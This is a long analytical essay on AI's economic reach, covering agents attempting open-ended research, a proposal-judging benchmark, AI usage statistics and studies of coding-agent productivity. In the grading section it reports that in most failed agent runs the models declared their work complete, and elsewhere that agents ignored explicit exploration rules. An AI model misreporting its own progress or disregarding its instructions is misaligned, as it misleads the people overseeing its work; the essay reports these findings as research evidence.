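Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is an experiment they ran with a larger group, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It used the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a model that works with tables has changed in character.

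An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit and web access. It had to produce a paper worthy of the conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the two papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the surrounding agent software. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

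The research itself was poor. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches, but they dropped these after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which one grader called a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers that the agents consulted kept sending the drafts back. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, that agent failed in much the same ways, though it did find real-world data to work with.

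This is roughly what one would expect from the third description, but some of the failures had nothing to do with judgement. Both papers ran past the conference's nine-page limit, which a computer can check instantly. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, probably because they lost track of instructions over a long run. Research of this kind is both open-ended and long, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app on its own. That suggests open-endedness is a large part of the problem, though the two jobs also differ in other ways.

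Two papers are also a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The project's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in this kind of research. The experiment would also have to be repeated later to show that the gap between engineering and research is growing.

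### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a smaller test, isolates the choice of what to work on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. A model sees both proposals and picks one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher.

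The researchers reached even the human figure only after discussion and filtering. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgements raised agreement to 68 percent, and keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores raised it to 77 percent. So for many ordinary pairs of proposals, there may be no agreed answer for a model to learn.

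The test is also small, with only 92 pairs. A model guessing at random would score between about 40 and 60 percent 95 times out of 100, so even Fable 5's result is at the edge of what luck could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models at agent tasks, scored near chance. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within roughly that 40 to 60 percent range, and with so few pairs it is hard to tell which model is better.

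A reader's comment under the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. A deeper problem is that experts can be wrong about proposals. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests with models from 2024 and 2025 in which judges found AI-written research ideas more novel than human ones. Once experts had carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. A model that disagrees with the experts on TASTE could occasionally be right and still be marked wrong.

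### Uneven results within technical work

OpenAI's research staff give their agents both checkable and open-ended tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates for 1 August to 18 October of 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

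If AI's strength were simply coding, one would expect it to do better at serving models than at watching training runs, since the first is a programming task and the second is closer to supervision. Checkability explains the reverse result a little better. A training run produces a steady stream of numbers, and a sudden jump in one of them is easy to notice. Serving code has to be fast and correct on many chips at once, and some faults may appear only under real traffic. But engineers can measure its speed and compare its output automatically, so the work is hardly open-ended. AI may do worse at it just because it is difficult, or because models have little public code of this kind to learn from.

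Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If researchers stop assigning the kinds of problems that agents handle badly, the success rate will rise even if the agents have not improved. In interviews, according to The Rundown AI, the researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

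### Grading open-ended work

If the obstacle is the lack of a grader, developers can try to build one with a written marking scheme, which breaks a large judgement into small ones. For the memo on Brazil, a panel of managers might allot 3 marks for estimating import duties, 3 for comparing shops with online sales, 2 for saying what evidence would change the recommendation and 2 for clarity. Another model marks each memo against this list, and the total serves as the reward. Training can then favour a memo with 8 marks over one with 5. Surge AI's tax assignments show that marking schemes can cover professional work in some detail, and that models still do that work badly.

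A marking scheme rewards only what its writers thought of. If they didn't think to ask why the company wants to expand at all, an answer that raises the question gets no marks for it, even if that is the best advice. The research experiment also shows that agents can have a marking scheme and use it badly. Their AI reviewer, which applied the conference's own review form, found many of the faults that the human graders later considered fatal, but it listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. However, the agents only consulted the form as they worked, and training a model on such reviews could have a larger effect.

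That would require AI graders that can recognise good work. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* compares human reviewers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system. The humans gave accepted papers an average score of 6.54 and rejected papers 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. The AI reviewer's averages were 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25. The comparison favours the humans, because conferences use reviewers' scores to decide which papers to accept. Even so, a gap of 0.25 points provides little signal for training unless the AI reviewer is very consistent.

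In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the same AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' stricter in-house reviewer never accepted a draft. It was right about these two papers, but since both were bad, the result doesn't show whether it recognises quality or rejects everything. Models are also poor judges of whether they have finished. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that when ten models worked in Claude Code, 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message saying the work was complete.

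A grader does not need to be perfect. One that agreed with experts 60 percent of the time would reward the worse proposal in two out of five comparisons, but those mistakes would average out over enough comparisons if they were random, though not if they were consistent. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when comparing two proposals for the same prompt, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Training with such a grader would produce proposals that follow the prompt ever more closely, even when the prompt is dull.

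### Whether judgement comes with general ability

Developers may not need a special grader if judgement improves as models improve generally. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at writing laboratory protocols. These tasks may still be checkable, though, because a question without multiple-choice answers can have a right answer and a protocol can be tried in the laboratory. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at choosing what to do when instructions are ambiguous, and at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome.

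The interviews at OpenAI provide more direct evidence. The researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers' edge in ideas would last. These are the impressions of people whose company sells the agents, but they also complained freely about the agents' judgement.

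The TASTE results are weak evidence against this view, because two of the best models at agent tasks scored near chance. In the research experiment, letting Claude Opus 4.8 reason at length improved its writing and its reading of the literature, but the agents still gave up on good ideas too early.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer another explanation of why AI's abilities are so uneven. They think progress is fast where training data and measures of success are plentiful, and slow elsewhere. They asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often filled it with impossible positions, such as one in which it was White's turn and Black was already in check. The application had already loaded a software library that could test positions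 instantly, but the models did not use it to check theirs. Newer models may well manage this task, but the example shows that models can fail at work that is easy to check if training has not taught them to check it.

### Observations that would separate the descriptions

The three descriptions lead to different expectations about where AI should save a lot of labour.

| Kind of work | Coding tool | General reasoning technology | Strong at checkable work |
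|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that a test exposes | large saving | large saving | large saving |
| Designing software that must last for years | large saving | large saving | small saving |
| Reconciling accounts, proving theorems | small saving | large saving | large saving |
| Choosing a research question or a business strategy | small saving | large saving | small saving |

Most of the available data is about work like that in the first row, where all three descriptions agree. Mathematical proofs, which belong in the third row, show that AI's abilities extend beyond software, as do results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with one version of the software surrounding the model and 99.9 percent with another. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. A defender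 of the coding-tool description can answer that few employers pay for proofs or games, but savings among bookkeepers would be harder to dismiss.

The last row separates the general description from the third one, and the research experiment and TASTE both favour the third. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers and with stronger models. If agents with no special training in research start producing papers that experts accept, that would support the general description. If they succeed only after developers have built reliable graders for research, that would mean the line between checkable and open-ended work is real but can shift, and a forecaster would need to know how much such a grader costs in each profession.

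Researchers could also test this directly by training one copy of a model only on checkable tasks and leaving another copy unchanged. Experts would then compare the two copies' memos and research plans without knowing which copy wrote which. Including short open-ended tasks and long checkable ones would show whether the agents in the research experiment failed because nobody could grade the work automatically or because six days was too long.

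## How users, companies and economists treat AI today

Forecasters need to know what people use AI for, as well as what it can do in tests. The most detailed records come from the companies that sell it. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) uses software to match conversations with its model Claude to the occupations that normally do such tasks. In a sample from 5 to 12 February 2026, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat website, though those occupations hold only about 4 percent of US jobs. We would expect this if AI were mainly a coding tool.

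### Two ways of counting

The June 2026 edition of the Index gives a different impression. This time Anthropic classified conversations by what they produced, and only about a sixth produced code or technical work. About a third produced written deliverables, such as documents and presentations, and about another third produced explanations, advice and other conversational answers.

Much of the apparent collapse in coding over four months comes from what Anthropic counted. A programmer who asks why a program keeps running out of memory is doing a computing task, but she gets an explanation rather than code. The June report still puts computing occupations at roughly 30 percent of Claude usage.

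The two figures also cover different products. The February figure covers only Claude.ai, while the June figure adds Cowork, an agent for office work. Neither includes Claude Code, which many programmers now use. Much of Claude Code's work goes through Anthropic's API, the interface that other software uses to call the model. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the computing share fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in API traffic. Coding can therefore shrink as a share of chat while people do more of it overall. The API figures are also distorted, because Claude Code splits a job into many small requests and Anthropic's software labels each one as a separate task.

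Counting conversations also gives a quick question the same weight as a day's project. Anthropic found that a work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) as the median one, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Suppose one conversation in six builds an app and the other five each produce an explanation. Code would then make up a sixth of the conversations but about three quarters of the tokens, and about three quarters of the bill for customers who pay by the token.

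Much of the variety in chat comes from outside paid work. Personal use made up around 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Growth forecasts can't count the benefits of personal use, such as a better recipe, as higher output. But in work conversations alone, Anthropic found that the most common products were still documents and reports, at 20 percent, followed by explanations and email drafts.

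### What workers report

The St. Louis Fed relies on a national survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, which covers a broader cross-section of the workforce than Anthropic's customers. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers asked nearly 14,000 workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which they did. Those who used AI at work then picked the tasks it regularly helped with. The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026.

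| Occupation | Workers who use AI for their job (percent) |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 81.2 |
| Public relations specialists | 80.4 |
| Personal financial advisors | 79.7 |
| Chief executives | 79.7 |
| Software developers | 78.8 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8 |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 |

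Software developers are near the top in AI use, but so are people who write press releases or give financial advice. The St. Louis Fed describes AI use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But in fewer than 3 percent of tasks does the share of workers using AI for the task exceed half, and it doesn't exceed 70 percent for any task.

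These results support the view that AI is general in use, but they give little information about how much work it does. A public relations specialist who gets help with one press release a week counts the same as a developer whose agent runs all day. Average weekly hours of use among people who use AI at work have been flat since late 2024. The figures may also be too low, since some people don't notice the AI built into other software.

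### Why the survey and the chat logs disagree

The survey and the suppliers' records give very different pictures of computing work. In their working paper, the St. Louis Fed researchers and their co-authors compared how much AI use each source assigns to designing computer systems or applications. The share was 16.7 percent in Anthropic's data, 0.5 percent in OpenAI's, 0.1 percent in Microsoft's and 2.0 percent in the survey. (The Anthropic data came from a release of March 2025, so it is older than the February sample.)

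Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A task's share of all chats is

c = ω × a × n / C

where ω measures how common the task is in the economy, a is the share of people doing it who use AI for it, n is the number of chats it takes each time, and C is the total number of chats. Suppose programming and bookkeeping are equally common and half the people who do each use AI. If a programming job takes eight chats and a bookkeeping job takes two, programming will account for 80 percent of the chats, although adoption is the same in both.

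The other part comes from how chats are classified. The software that sorts them has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it tends to assign labels that describe a basic activity. It assigned more than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats to "Edit written materials or documents", a task that the official US list gives only to occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers. People in other occupations edit too, but as part of tasks such as writing a legal brief or a research report. Similarly, when an accountant asks for a script to match payments with invoices, the chat may be labelled as computing rather than accounting because of the form of the request.

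The correlation between Anthropic's and OpenAI's task shares is only 0.38 across 332 kinds of activity, but it rises to 0.94 across nine broad groups. Microsoft's data still differ from both. *Working with AI* (2025), which classifies conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, found that people mostly use it to create, process and communicate information, in occupations across many sectors. Suppliers attract different customers, so a forecaster who treated Anthropic's logs as representative of all AI use would overstate the share that is coding.

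### What sellers describe and what customers buy

Anthropic describes its market very broadly. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of listing its shares. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) quotes the company's definition of cognitive work as "the application of knowledge, reasoning, and judgment to produce economic value". Anthropic values the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025 at more than $40 trillion. SpaceX had earlier claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). The required industry code on the cover of Anthropic's filing, 7372, is for prepackaged software.

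The $40 trillion is an estimate of what the work is worth, not a forecast of Anthropic's revenue. Scherer takes the passage to mean that AI could do virtually all knowledge work, although the words he quotes are about making knowledge workers more productive. He also thinks the number is far too high. US wages and salaries total about $12 trillion a year. He assumes that knowledge workers earn two thirds of that, or $8 trillion, and that the US accounts for 43 percent of such work worldwide, which gives a global total of $18.6 trillion.

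His result depends heavily on the 43 percent, an estimate for "knowledge and technology intensive" work that may not fit everything that managers, lawyers and teachers do. With a US share of 20 percent, the same $8 trillion would give $40 trillion. Wages also leave out the profit employers make from the work. Neither figure helps much with a growth forecast, because we can't tell from the size of a market how much of it AI can improve.

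Customers' spending is a better guide to how companies treat AI today. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. Yet in the third quarter, that spending was less than 0.1 percent of these customers' total expenses. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its revenue is more concentrated than its customer list suggests.

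Outside programming, spending per person is small. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that spending averages under $75 a month per person for users of Claude's enterprise version who don't write code. The benefit could still be larger than the spending. Workers who do the kinds of tasks in the February sample earn an average of $47.90 an hour in the United States, so saving an hour and a half would roughly cover the monthly cost. But such low spending makes it unlikely that firms are already handing over most of an office worker's job.

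Anthropic sells Claude Code as "our coding agent" and Cowork as "our knowledge work agent". According to the filing, Cowork's adoption has outpaced Claude Code's at the same age, which is some evidence of demand beyond software. However, Cowork came out in January 2026, eleven months after Claude Code, when Anthropic had more customers and many of them had already seen what an agent could do.

### Why economists changed their minds

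Many economists were sceptical about AI's importance until recently. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer in April, describes what changed some of their minds. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago thought ChatGPT too unreliable for most professional work when it appeared in 2022. He changed his view in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that worked through a question step by step before answering. He called it "a paradigm shift" and began to think of AI as a possible industrial revolution.

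For others, the turning point came in early 2026 with Claude Code and the spread of agents. When Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution tried the new tools, she found that she no longer needed students and recent graduates for basic research. She expects people who deal with clients or make strategic decisions to be safer for now. Furman reached a similar conclusion about the junior and senior jobs he had held at the White House.

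Imas's reason fits the description of AI as a general reasoning technology, since what impressed him was its reasoning. Kinder's experience fits too, because research assistance isn't software development, even if a coding product helped start the change. But economists see AI used on tasks that suit it unusually well. In the St. Louis Fed's survey, preparing research reports and analysing data for trends are among the ten tasks with the highest adoption, at 60.7 and 57.5 percent. An economist who no longer needs a research assistant has therefore learned more about AI's effect on research assistance than about its effect on the work of a nurse or a site manager.

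Most economists had not concluded that AI was already changing the economy either. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania expected large effects but did not think AI had yet affected the labour market or company productivity. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab thought the discussion focused too much on what the technology can do. She pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have replaced them.

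### What use reveals about ability

If people use AI mostly for code, it is tempting to conclude that AI is mostly good at code. The St. Louis Fed paper has a simple model that shows what is wrong with this. A worker uses AI for a task only if

g > μ + ξ + ε

where g is the gain in productivity, μ is the cost of any barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a privacy rule, ξ is the worker's own reluctance or lack of experience, and ε covers whatever is peculiar to that worker and that task. Suppose AI could save a medical secretary an hour a week, but getting approval to use it with patient records would cost her the equivalent of two. She won't use it. A programmer who saves twenty minutes and needs nobody's permission will. The records of use will then show AI at work where it helps less.

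A common measure of AI exposure predicts that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 percent do. The researchers suspect that privacy rules, liability and rigid procedures limit use, though they did not measure these barriers directly. By contrast, 75.7 percent of computer and office machine repairers use AI, roughly double the predicted rate. The researchers think workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs find uses that the exposure scores don't include.

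Early customers are another possible reason for coding's large share of AI use. Anthropic found that longer-standing users were more likely to ask for help with work such as AI research and version control, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores. The St. Louis Fed's results also suggest that experience matters. The task alone explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the worker's identity together explain 44 percent. But early customers can't fully explain coding's large share, because computing occupations also lead in AI use in a survey designed to represent the entire workforce.

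Easy checking may also raise coding's share of AI use, since it would make developers more willing to let an agent work alone. It doesn't explain why financial advisors and chief executives use AI about as often as developers do. They may use it for drafts and background reading, which they can judge for themselves before relying on them. High adoption in those jobs is therefore weaker evidence of AI's ability than it seems, and low adoption among medical secretaries is likewise weak evidence that AI can't do their work.

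Product design may matter as well. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, objected in June 2026 that companies still design their agent products around software. Anthropic's data offer some support. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one instruction. The gap in ratings narrowed but remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same class of model.

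People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of design. Since September, Anthropic has been merging Cowork into Claude.ai, which gives people who came to chat access to an agent. If the chat design was limiting how much they delegated, they should start delegating more of their office work even without a better model.

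## How much AI speeds up software work, and how much more software results

Programmers use AI heavily, but that doesn't show how much more software they produce. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from more than 30 million code changes on the hosting site GitHub, that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. The gain is small if developers could have written most of those functions almost as fast themselves, but it could be larger than the share suggests if AI lets them take on work they would otherwise have dropped.

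Researchers have measured the gain from AI at different stages of software production. A developer writes lines of code and saves them in small batches called commits. When a piece of work is ready, she submits it as a pull request. Colleagues review it and either merge it into the main program or send it back. The team then releases a new version to users. A tool can double the number of lines without doubling the number of releases, so results that seem to conflict may describe different stages.

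### Experiments with early tools

Peng and colleagues (2023) timed programmers on a single task, writing a web server in JavaScript. Some had GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines as the programmer typed. They finished 55.8 percent faster than the rest, according to the summary in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). A small new program with a clear specification suits AI well, because nobody has to understand old code or find out what a customer wants.

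Cui and colleagues ran randomised experiments on autocomplete with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American company. Developers with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks on average. Weekly pull requests rose by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft but only 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

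Both experiments are now out of date because the tools they tested could not run programs or correct their own mistakes. Many of the percentages people quote about AI and programming still come from them.

### METR's two trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then allowed AI on a random selection of them and forbade it on the rest. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20 percent faster. One plausible reason is that a developer who already knows exactly where a change belongs can spend longer correcting an AI suggestion than writing the code.

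METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It had 57 participants, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The table gives the results that METR published in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
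| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates moved towards a speed-up, but both later intervals include zero. METR also warned that the second trial's results are unreliable, mainly because of selection effects. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

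An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 74, or by 26 percent. If she keeps the last two out of the trial because she dreads doing them by hand, the researchers measure a saving of only 10 percent on the remaining eight. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after she has chosen which tasks to submit.

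Other problems also distorted the results. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

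It has considered paying more for shorter and more intensive experiments, or setting everyone the same tasks. Another option is to assign AI access by developer instead of by task, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but give anyone who hates working without AI even more reason to stay out of the study.

### What developers say they gain

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they depend on people's judgement, which was badly wrong in METR's first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

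The two measures differ because people take on more of the tasks that AI makes faster. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive display of her data that would have taken two days by hand. She finished the task many times faster, but she might not have built the display at all without AI, and it may add little to her research.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

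METR also estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time its staff had spent. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds and expects the true gain in productivity to be substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give the agent. If such tasks had previously taken a tenth of someone's week, doing them 13 times as fast would let that person finish only about 10 percent more work overall.

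### Microsoft's move to command-line agents

Microsoft had enough engineers using agents that researchers could study the tools' effect without forbidding AI to anyone. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers direct by typing instructions in a terminal. For engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026, they predicted how many pull requests the group would have merged without it, based on the group's earlier record and the output of colleagues who never used the tools.

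Through 29 April, the adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent). The gain was 29.4 percent in February and 20.0 percent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the engineers could already use older versions of Copilot in their code editors, so the 24 percent is roughly what agents added to earlier AI tools. Cui and colleagues measured their 26 percent gain by comparing autocomplete with no such tool.

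The engineers chose when to start using a coding agent, which weakens the result. Someone about to begin a heavy stretch of coding has a good reason to try one, and would have merged more pull requests anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked their method by pretending the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no effect. That makes a general flaw in the prediction less likely, but it doesn't rule out that something else happened to adopters in January.

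They also compared each engineer's output across different weeks. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1 percent more when they used it on five or more days. Some of this difference must arise because people use a coding tool more often in weeks when they have more code to write, so the researchers treat the result as an association. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

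Results from open-source projects look less favourable. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects that began accepting pull requests from agents with similar projects that had not. Where agents were the first visible AI tool, monthly commits rose 36 percent and added lines rose 77 percent. Where developers had already used an AI code editor, commits rose only 3 percent and added lines fell 6 percent, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

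This does not necessarily contradict the Microsoft result, because the second group had only 117 projects and 73 comparison projects. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 14 percent in commits to a rise of about 23 percent. Most of these projects also adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025, when the models were weaker than the ones Microsoft's engineers used.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Vibe Coding* that AI speeds up work on new programs but helps less with old and established ones, or even slows developers down. This could help reconcile the conflicting studies. It would fit the large gain on Peng's new web server and the loss in METR's first trial. It fits the Microsoft result less well, since a software company that old presumably has a lot of mature code. No study in their review was designed to test the idea, so the effect of the code's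 age hasn't been separated from the effects of the developers' skill and the model's date.

### From lines of code to releases

The largest percentages come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents are ones a developer supervises while they work.

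| Outcome | Autocomplete (percent) | Interactive agents (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228.2 | +741.3 |
| Files changed | +50.8 | +187.0 |
| Commits | +35.9 | +109.1 |
| Pull requests | +11.0 | +65.5 |
| Projects worked on | +13.6 | +25.5 |
| Releases | +10.2 | +20.3 |

The 741 percent is an average of each developer's percentage change, which Demirer and colleagues calculate by counting a hobbyist as much as a professional. It therefore doesn't show that total code production rose more than eightfold. If a hobbyist goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and a professional from 20 to 24, the average change is 110 percent, although their combined output rises by only 29 percent. In the data, interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent for the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent for the most active.

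People also tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any computer, seemed to raise them by 23 percent. Docker may help developers, but even if timing explained the entire 23 percent, most of the 109 percent increase for agents would remain.

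The gains shrink at almost every step towards a release. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as testing and review. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the input it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so ρ is −3. With these values, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by 43 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises the next stage's output by about 59 percent, which is roughly the most that any amount of additional code can achieve.

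Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and its parameters suggestive. It holds human effort fixed at every stage, but a real developer who writes code faster can spend the time saved on testing. When the researchers assumed that interactive agents only speed up the writing of lines of code, the model underpredicted files, commits and pull requests by roughly two thirds, so agents evidently help with some of the later steps too. If agents come to help with testing and release as well, more of the gain should reach users.

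So far, little of the extra software seems to have reached users of consumer apps. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to around 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as a scheduling program for one hospital, which could be valuable.

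### Finished work at 718 companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) study companies' private work using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data include about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because these events include code changes, task tickets and calendar meetings, Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first lines of code to the finished feature.

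Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI at different times. Suppose one firm buys coding agents in March and another in October. By September, monthly pull requests have risen from 100 to 130 at the first firm and from 100 to 107 at the second. They would attribute the difference of 23 pull requests a month to the agents. This assumes that pull requests would otherwise have grown equally at both firms. They argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take some firms much longer than others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they started a large project.

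AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. These figures are lower than in some other studies, probably because they cover whole firms, including engineers who rarely or never used the tools.

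Chen and Stratton found that two measures of finished output rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The first was the number of resolved tickets in Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. A resolved ticket means that the code is running in the product. The second was the number of completed "epics", which are whole features or projects.

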